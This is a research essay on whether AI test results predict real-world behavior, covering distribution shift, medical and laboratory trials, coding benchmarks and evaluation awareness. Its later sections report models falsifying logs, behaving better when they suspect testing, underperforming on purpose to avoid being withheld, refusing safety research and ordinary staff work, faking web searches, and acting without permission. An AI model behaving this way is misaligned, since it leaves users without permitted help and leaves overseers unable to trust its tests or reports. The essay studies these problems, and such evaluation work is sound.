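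A simple calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose engineers calculate that a plant has a one-in-100,000 chance of a meltdown each year, but there is a 5% chance that they have missed something that makes the true figure one in 1,000. The overall chance is then

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00006

That is six times the calculated figure, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the estimates for known faults would barely change the total. Evacuation plans that cover a wider area, or more distance between reactors on the same site, could reduce the harm from an accident even if nobody had foreseen its cause.

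## Do the results of AI tests carry over to use?

Developers of AI systems have to judge products that people will use for almost anything they can put into words, whereas airlines and reactor operators use their machines for a few known purposes. Most of these AI products run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. In this field, "model" means the trained program itself, not a description engineers use for calculation.

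Developers usually test a model in several ways before releasing it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behavior, for example by disguising a dangerous request. In a simulated task, the model gets tools such as a web browser and works through a longer job in a mock-up of a real setting. People then use the results to project, in Pinch's sense, how the model will behave after release.

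Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements for test results to carry over to use. The test must be large enough to separate a real difference from chance, and its inputs must represent those the model will meet there. A good result must also reflect a general property of the model, not just practice at that test. The valve firm's test met the first requirement but not the second. The third is rarely a problem for valves, but a model can do well on a benchmark because its training text contained the questions.

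Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, also calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and testers find none in 520 prompts. The chance of finding none is 0.99⁵²⁰ at the higher rate and 0.995⁵²⁰ at the lower one, so the result favors the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favors the lower one by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

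The calculation accounts only for chance, and a forecast also needs test prompts that resemble those of real users. Red-teamers deliberately choose prompts that don't, so a 30% success rate for their attempts doesn't mean that 30% of users will receive harmful answers. It does show that the model can produce such answers, which may be all the testers wanted to know.

### External validity and distribution shift

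External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a question of which people, tasks and settings a result applies to. The paper recommends reading a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

A common threat to external validity is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a test and those in use. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of clear questions correctly and 60% of vague ones. If 90% of the test questions are clear, it scores 91.5%. If only 30% of its users' questions are clear, it will be right 70.5% of the time. A developer who knows what share of users' questions are clear can correct the forecast, but it will still be too high if users' vague questions are harder than the vague ones in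 the test.

The data sometimes leave out the people who would reveal the shift. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out that an employer usually sees how well people perform only if it hires them, so a hiring system that is accurate for past employees may be wrong about the kinds of applicants the employer used to reject. They also warn that a system may accurately predict how long people stay in a job without measuring their diligence, because how long they stay also depends on working conditions and other job offers.

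The best-known attempt to measure a shift used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers had long used to compare image-recognition programs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original method as closely as they could. The programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. Programs that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too, which suggested that the test's rankings were still meaningful after years of competition on it.

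Much of the drop later turned out to come from how the new test was made. Recht's team had tried to make the new photographs as easy as the old ones by showing each to several workers and matching how often the workers agreed with its label. But with so few workers per photograph, some photographs with doubtful labels scored well by luck. The new pool contained more doubtful photographs than the old one, so more of them got into the test and made it harder than the original. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

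### Conversation has no agreed population

Recht's team had a procedure to follow, but none exists for open-ended conversation, because there is no agreed population of things people might say to a chatbot.

A company could sample from its records of past chats, much as Brunswik sampled moments from a student's day, but it would still have to decide whether to sample messages or people. Suppose 99 people each send one message a day and one person sends 99. That person would account for about half of a random sample of messages but only about 1% of a random sample of people. Either choice is defensible, but they may produce different scores.

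Past chats also reflect how people used the previous product, and people bring harder problems to a better model. Each message depends on the model's last answer, so a new model also changes what people write next. Benchmark designers usually avoid this difficulty by asking single questions that contain everything the model needs. Some studies have measured what happens when real people ask the questions.

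### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a study with 1,298 adults in Britain (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in this control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

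| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model during a conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant, after the conversation | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with AI help. When choosing what to do, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time. People using the models were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

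Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which a third were correct, and users were not very good at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

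Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored under 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with another LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on a scenario did not predict people's results on it.

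The gap between models and users may be somewhat smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favors long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave things out. The researchers collected their data in the autumn of 2024, so the models are now old. The figures therefore don't reliably predict how people would do with a chatbot today, but they are good evidence that an exam score can fail to measure an entire step between a model's knowledge and a patient's decision.

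### Novices in a laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Much of the evidence comes from written tests. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Jasper Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialties.

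Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put that kind of ability to a physical test. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

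Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

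On other measures, the AI group tended to do somewhat better. In growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

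Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models' high scores on written tests did not lead to more completed experiments. Experts write the benchmark questions and use technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one task. Some skills are also hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may not have used the models as well as they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. However, in the cell-growing task, people who used the models more did no better.

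The trial's conditions also differed from those of real use. The organizers supplied a working laboratory and split the process into separate tasks, which made the job easier than for someone starting alone. But they also banned homework and stopped after eight weeks, while a determined person could keep going. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a similar trial with that year's models, so it is still unclear how much they would help a novice in a laboratory.

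### Code that passes and code that people accept

Software allows a more direct comparison because people already have a routine for deciding whether to use a piece of code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Epoch AI, a research institute, called the benchmark's set-up realistic because the model receives what a maintainer, someone who looks after the project, would see. The model writes a fix and automated tests check whether it works, but a maintainer considering the same fix would also read the code.

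METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three such projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. As a check, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

Even on that scale, the approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed. Some of these fixes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study dates from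 2025.

The automated tests can also reject working solutions that differ from the developers' own because, as OpenAI explains, developers write such tests to check one particular change. In February 2026 the company audited 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, it found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

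But METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of 27 problems. Both results could be right, since a test can be too strict without rejecting a good fix in that sample. A single score can therefore understate how many problems a model can solve and overstate how many of its fixes a maintainer would accept.

### One model, two set-ups

An LLM usually runs with other software. In a test, this software is called the harness. It gives the LLM tools, memory and instructions, and can change the score.

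Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, but 95% with a harness that uses the model developer's own features for managing the information the model works with.

The score from the standard harness is more relevant to someone comparing models from different companies. A customer who plans to use the developer's features would learn more from the second score, while one who connects the model to their own software could get results worse than both scores. None of them can tell from a puzzle score how well the model will handle their own work.

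Differences in set-up affect ordinary products too. Most researchers send questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program query the model directly, while most of the public uses a chatbot. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 50 health questions both ways, three times each, to two versions of the GPT model behind ChatGPT.

| Average result | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
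|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| Answers that invited the user to continue | 70.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 67.3% |

With GPT-5.3, the chatbot was more likely than the API to invite the user to continue, but with GPT-5.4 it was less likely. A researcher who used the difference measured for GPT-5.3 to correct results for GPT-5.4 would have made those results worse.

The medical content differed much less. For GPT-5.3, two answers to the same question shared about 65% of their additional medical concepts if both came through the same route, and 62% if they came through different routes. Findings about which illnesses the model mentions might therefore carry over reasonably well from the API to the chatbot, but findings about whether it asks patients for more information would not. Pu and colleagues used new conversations without memory or medical records, so the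 gap may be wider for people who have been talking to ChatGPT for months.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Some testers deliberately make the set-up unlike the product. In the laboratory trial, for example, the models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Testing without them makes sense for finding out what malicious people could do with a model if a safeguard failed or they stole the model. It is less useful for predicting what customers will experience.

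To get from such a test to the released product, people also need to know how well the safeguards work. Suppose that without them a model gives a dangerously useful answer to 30% of harmful requests, and that the safeguards block 98% of such requests. The chance that one request succeeds is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%. But if someone tries 100 different wordings, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

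1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

In practice, the attempts would not be independent. The company might notice and close the account after the fifth attempt, or the user might find a trick that works every time. Neither a test of the model alone nor a test in which ordinary users make one request each can show which is more likely.

A test without safeguards is most informative when the result is low. If the models gave novices in the laboratory little benefit without classifiers, the released versions would probably have given the same people no more, because classifiers could hardly have helped them. The Comet's engineers reasoned similarly when they knew that the conditions missing from their tank test would only have shortened the cabin's life. But this reasoning covers only one of the differences between the trial and real use. Hong and colleagues warn that their result does not estimate the worst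 case, partly because better software around the models could make them more helpful.

### Where scores do track usefulness

Durand and Lesley's propeller models were wrong about power by 6% to 10% but still helped designers choose between propellers. AI benchmarks can be useful in the same way. The ImageNet programs scored lower on the new photographs but stayed in roughly the same order. In METR's study, maintainers approved more fixes from newer models, as the benchmark would suggest. Approval seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but METR considers that finding shaky. It still recommends benchmarks as one piece of evidence about a model's usefulness.

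Even the ranking of the models may not carry over to use. In the Oxford medical study, GPT-4o tested without users chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for Llama 3. Neither the people who used GPT-4o nor those who used Llama 3 did significantly better than the control group.

Other medical trials have found large benefits. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, 85.3% of the students with an LLM chose the correct diagnosis, and none of the others did. Doctors may benefit too, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that they also relied on the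 models when they shouldn't have.

Medically trained users probably know better which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to doubt. But the students and the British public also worked on different cases, so we can't tell from the two trials how much of the difference was due to training. Together they suggest that users can draw on a model's knowledge, but that its exam score alone is not enough to tell whether they will.

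### What a model can do and what it will do

People often use the same test to judge both a model's capability (what it can do under favorable conditions) and how it will behave in use. Its behavior in use also depends on its propensities (what it tends to do when it has a choice), how often the relevant situation comes up, and the people and safeguards around it.

A single success can settle the first question if it is genuine and others can repeat it. Failure is less conclusive, because a model that fails with one harness may succeed with another. The second question requires something like a sample of real use, which even a thousand successes in an artificial setting may not provide. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

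The distinction matters most for loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Some studies covered several properties, making 25 assessments in all. For each assessment, three of the reviewers rated whether the study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

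The reviewers gave none of the 25 studies the top rating for external validity. They marked 24 "proceed with caution" and one "insufficient." In many of the studies, researchers put a model in a contrived crisis or told it to pursue some goal whatever the consequences. Such an experiment can show that a model is able to deceive people, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a model would do so in an office. Overall, the reviewers called loss of control "weakly plausible," meaning that the evidence for it is limited, not that the danger is small.

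These ratings depend heavily on judgment. The reviewers found that stricter scoring would reduce most of the properties to "speculative," while more generous scoring would raise two of them to "highly plausible." Their rules also let a study earn the strongest verdict without good external validity, as long as it did well on the other two questions. One study that earned it this way concluded that models probably lacked situational awareness, the ability to understand and use facts about their own circumstances. That conclusion may have been sound for the models and tasks in the study, but it is a weak basis for predicting how models will behave after release. The review also covers only models released up to mid-2025.

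Uuk and colleagues say that poor external validity may lead people to underestimate the real risk. They acknowledge elsewhere that it could also lead people to overestimate it, because a contrived crisis may provoke behavior that would rarely occur in ordinary work. Without evidence from use, nobody can tell which error is larger. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could ever get such evidence for the most dangerous properties, since the most realistic way to find out whether a model can spread across the internet and evade its developers would be to let it try.

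## What changes when the system can tell that it is being tested?

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesel cars exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, when driven on American roads. The limit was 0.043 grams per kilometer. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both cars met the limit in a laboratory, where the wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds.

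Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognize the laboratory test. According to the EPA's notice of violation in September 2015, the software checked the speed, the barometric pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody needs to turn when a car is on rollers. The car ran its full pollution controls when these matched the official test, but the software made the controls less effective on the road.

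The laboratory test of the Volkswagens was precise, and other laboratories could repeat it. With the M16 and the Aloha 737, testers had left out some condition of use, such as a different powder or salty air. The Volkswagens, however, behaved differently because they were being tested. If a system changes its behavior when it detects a test, then test and use differ in a relevant respect, however realistic everything else is. Engineers could have simulated hills and headwinds in the laboratory, and the cars would still have passed as long as the software detected the rollers.

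The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real, but in only 1% when it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 80% of test scenarios and in 5% of conversations with users. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of cases. In use, the rate will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6%.

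Let *s* be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test and *r* the same share in use. Let *a* be its rate of misbehavior when it suspects a test and *b* its rate when it doesn't. Then

rate in test − rate in use = (*s* − *r*) × (*a* − *b*)

The error disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in testing and in real use, or if suspicion doesn't change its behavior. To know how far to trust a test, people therefore need evidence about how often the model suspects a test in each setting and how much suspicion changes its behavior.

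### Reading what the model writes

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read that reasoning.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported results from an experimental training run. They gave the model alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The model's reasoning described the situation as such a test in 2% of cases early in training and 20.6% late in training.

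OpenAI later explained in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that the run was part of training its o3 model, before any safety training. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no alignment tests. An AI model can therefore learn to recognize a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes a smaller training run in which mentions of tests became more common even though researchers had removed every example that mentioned one before training began.

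Developers now report evaluation awareness in their system cards, the documents they publish about new models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites examples from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

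But a model that writes nothing about a test may still have recognized it. In one of OpenAI's alignment tests, a model can falsify a log to hide that a reading was over the limit. At the end of capability training, the model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 54.9% of runs. By o3's release, that share had fallen to 2.7%, and misaligned actions had fallen from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or to stop writing about oversight.

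### Asking the model and looking inside it

Testers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with leading models of the time. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports their main result as a score of about 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing would score 0.5.

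Smaller models with openly available weights do worse. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them on part of the same collection. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

These scores show what a model can do when asked, which may be more than it does unasked. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the question itself also hints at a test. And some models may have seen similar questions in training. Uuk and colleagues found that studies of models' knowledge of their own situation had not managed to separate that knowledge from memorization.

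To avoid asking the model whether it was being tested, Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that sorts the activity inside a network into two classes. In Meta's Llama 3.3, the probe scored 0.816 at telling test questions from real ones. When they applied it to four existing sets of deception tests, it classed between 37% and 100% of the material in each set as test-like, which suggests that the model represented many of these tests as artificial.

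But a probe may detect a prompt's format rather than the model's awareness of being tested. Devbunova trained a probe on a smaller Llama model in the usual way, by contrasting benchmark questions with messages from users. She then had another model rewrite the users' messages as multiple-choice questions and word problems, and the probe classed 94.5% of these as tests. When she trained a probe on examples that mixed both formats with both purposes, the error fell to 7.2%. Nayan and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked models directly. One model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance, once the format no longer indicated the answer.

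This is a serious objection to the claim that models understand that they are being tested, but it matters less for predicting their behavior. Volkswagen's software responded only to signs such as an unmoving steering wheel, with no understanding of regulators. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when they arrive in exam format, a test in that format will be misleading, whether or not the model knows what an exam is. The objection does change the remedy, because a tester can often fix the format.

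Different measures of evaluation awareness also agree poorly. Heidari and colleagues compared a probe's readings with what six open models wrote about being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no better than with a probe pointed in a random direction. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, although the probe could distinguish test questions from real ones in all six. Anyone reporting that a model is "5% evaluation-aware" therefore needs to say how they measured it.

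### Does suspicion change behavior?

In the most direct experiments, researchers alter a model's awareness that it is being tested and observe how it behaves. Hobbhahn describes two from the work with OpenAI. In the first, researchers deleted passages about being tested from a model's reasoning, and the model acted covertly more often. In the second, they inserted such passages from other transcripts into reasoning that had none, and the model acted covertly less often. Both results suggest that awareness made the model behave better, though the changes explained only part of its behavior.

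In a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic weakened features inside the network that were linked to fake or suspicious content. Hobbhahn reports that the model then wrote less about tests and misbehaved more, although he thinks questions remain about what caused what.

One such question is whether the features linked to test awareness also affect other behavior, such as refusal. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being tested. Across several models and benchmarks, between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers mentioned a test. Holding these neurons at their ordinary levels reduced that to at most 1.4%. It also reduced refusals of harmful requests in the model they studied most closely.

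But refusals also fell in runs where the model had never mentioned a test, and the loss of such mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. The same neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When the researchers preserved that direct contribution, about half of the lost refusals came back, though the model still rarely mentioned tests. Experiments that suppress awareness inside a network can therefore make awareness seem more important than it is.

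Telling a model about its situation is simpler but ambiguous. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added statement.

| Added statement | Requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |

Both statements made the models more cautious, and the claim that the situation was real did so slightly more. If the models behaved better only because they believed they were in a test, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any sign that the matter is serious makes the models more cautious, or perhaps they didn't believe what they read.

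Awareness can also increase without behavior improving. In the run where mentions of a test rose about tenfold, OpenAI found no significant net change in misaligned actions in a test it examined closely. In another test, a model learns that a high score will stop its developers from releasing it. Between the end of capability training and release, reasoning about grading and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Other things changed during that training, so awareness may not be the cause. But this test gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, so *a* could well be higher than *b*. Testers shouldn't assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

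In some studies, awareness of being tested is too rare to matter much. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares how models' written reasoning treats hints about a preferred answer when the hints come from the user versus a tool. Eleven of the 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of runs in every condition. The main difference between user and tool hints remained when the researchers excluded runs that mentioned a test. That check can't rule out awareness the models never wrote down.

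### Separating the task from the surroundings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to find out how models can tell that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also ran the scenarios, simulating the users and the results of the tested model's actions.

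A model might suspect such a scenario because of its surroundings, such as a user who doesn't sound human or a tool that is too convenient. It might also suspect the task, because a request to make an AI model care less about its own survival is unusual in itself. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues compared three kinds of material:

- records of AISI staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, for their own work
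- the same kinds of tasks, run in the simulated surroundings
- the sabotage scenarios, run in the simulated surroundings

The first two differ in their surroundings but not in their tasks. When models saw one of each and had to pick the test, most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. So the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But all the models that made the comparison could tell the sabotage scenarios from the staff's real work much more easily. In their reasoning, they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject, which suggests that they were now recognizing the test by its task.

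The Opus preview mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't read that model's reasoning. Mentioning a test also doesn't always mean that a model believed it was in one, since models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real.

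These figures are harder to interpret because the AI running the scenario can rewind the conversation and try again when the tested model's output expresses suspicion. Counting only the last attempt would make the scenario look more convincing than it was at first, so Souly and colleagues also reported averages over all attempts.

They found no confirmed sabotage, but they warn that their scenarios could have missed a model that commits sabotage only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. The two newest Claude models often refused to help with safety research in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the institute's staff with their own work, and one of those requests was only to format text that described the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the refusals weren't confined to tests.

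A more realistic scenario isn't always more convincing to a model. Hobbhahn recalls testers telling OpenAI's o4-mini about its successor in one scenario. The model rejected the idea that a model called o4 or o5 could exist, because it expected the next one to be GPT-5. The testers had to rewrite the scenario to fit the model's false beliefs. Testers may therefore have to choose between matching the conditions of use and keeping the model from suspecting a test.

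### What if the model is suspicious in use as well?

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If a company really asked a model to help change another model's values, the model would probably suspect a test then too, so its behavior in the scenario would still be a fair guide to its behavior in real use. Ivanov, who builds similar tests, wrote in an online discussion that models which expect tests all the time are "not that bad", as long as they can't tell tests from real use.

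The formula supports this argument, since the error is zero when *s* equals *r*. At present, though, the two can differ greatly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It classified only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of conventional tests.

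Equal rates would not be enough if the model suspected a test in different kinds of cases. The 5.38% were largely people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Suppose a model suspects a test in half of all cases in both settings. In the test, that half includes every dangerous request, but in use it is all homework, and the dangerous requests seem real. The model could then behave perfectly in the test and badly in use, even though *s* and *r* are both 50%. The formula does not capture this because it assumes that *a* and *b* are the same in both settings. The argument therefore works only if suspicion is equally common in both settings for the same kind of task, which is what Souly and colleagues had in mind.

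A model may also behave well only because it believes someone is monitoring it. OpenAI points out that such a model could stop when it concludes that nobody is, for example where the company keeps few records for privacy reasons. The model would pass a test and do well in most real use, but misbehave where people were least likely to notice.

### Re-running recorded conversations

One way to make a system as likely to suspect a test in testing as in real use is to build the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a recorded conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the rates serve as a forecast of the new model's behavior in real use. After release, the same grader checks real conversations to measure how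 accurate the forecast was.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the re-run conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. By contrast, the model reasoned about grading or oversight in at least 62% of runs in conventional alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, versus 54% for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. It was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, including 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by at least half.

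The largest error was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been that the software used to re-run old conversations differed from the real product. This mismatch caused more of the largest errors than changes in what people asked did. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is somewhat reassuring about using old conversations to test a new model, at least when the two models are as similar as successive versions of GPT-5.

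Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to test in this way. A recorded task may have involved editing files or sending messages, and letting an unreleased model do so for real could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge that saw a real and an imitated run side by side mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When they gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to networks, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% that guessing would produce.

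Outsiders, who can't use OpenAI's private records, can re-run conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

Records of real use are least helpful for finding rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing when testers re-run a million. Records also contain few situations like the institute's sabotage scenarios, because companies have probably not yet given models many tasks like the ones in those scenarios. Testers still have to invent these situations, and the task itself may give the model a cue that it is being tested.

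## How can the relevance of an AI evaluation be argued for and checked?

Regulators who approve a new airliner can't prove that its tests match real use, but they can rely on long service experience, engineers who correct designs after failures, and designs that change slowly. AI developers also have plenty of experience, but they have only recently begun to let outsiders investigate failures, and they change their designs constantly. They therefore need other ways to argue that an evaluation is relevant, and outsiders need ways to check the argument.

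### What aviation has and AI lacks

Chatbot failures are harder to notice than plane crashes, because someone who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad. Suppose one conversation in a million goes seriously wrong, users notice one in ten of these failures, and one in a hundred of those who notice reports it. A billion conversations will then contain 1,000 serious failures, and the company can expect to hear about one. Complaints alone would make the product look a thousand times safer than it is. Companies can also search their records with automated graders, but these check only for listed kinds of misbehavior, and some harm happens after the conversation ends.

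Between February 2024 and June 2026, the leading model on Epoch AI's capability index kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks, so a six-month study will usually describe a model that others have since overtaken. The figure includes changes of leader between rival companies, so it doesn't measure how long any one product stays the same.

A new version of a model can also be worse than the similar one before it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI's own tests caught the problem, but a regulator who treated 6.1 as a light modification of 6 would have been wrong.

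### The Hugging Face incident

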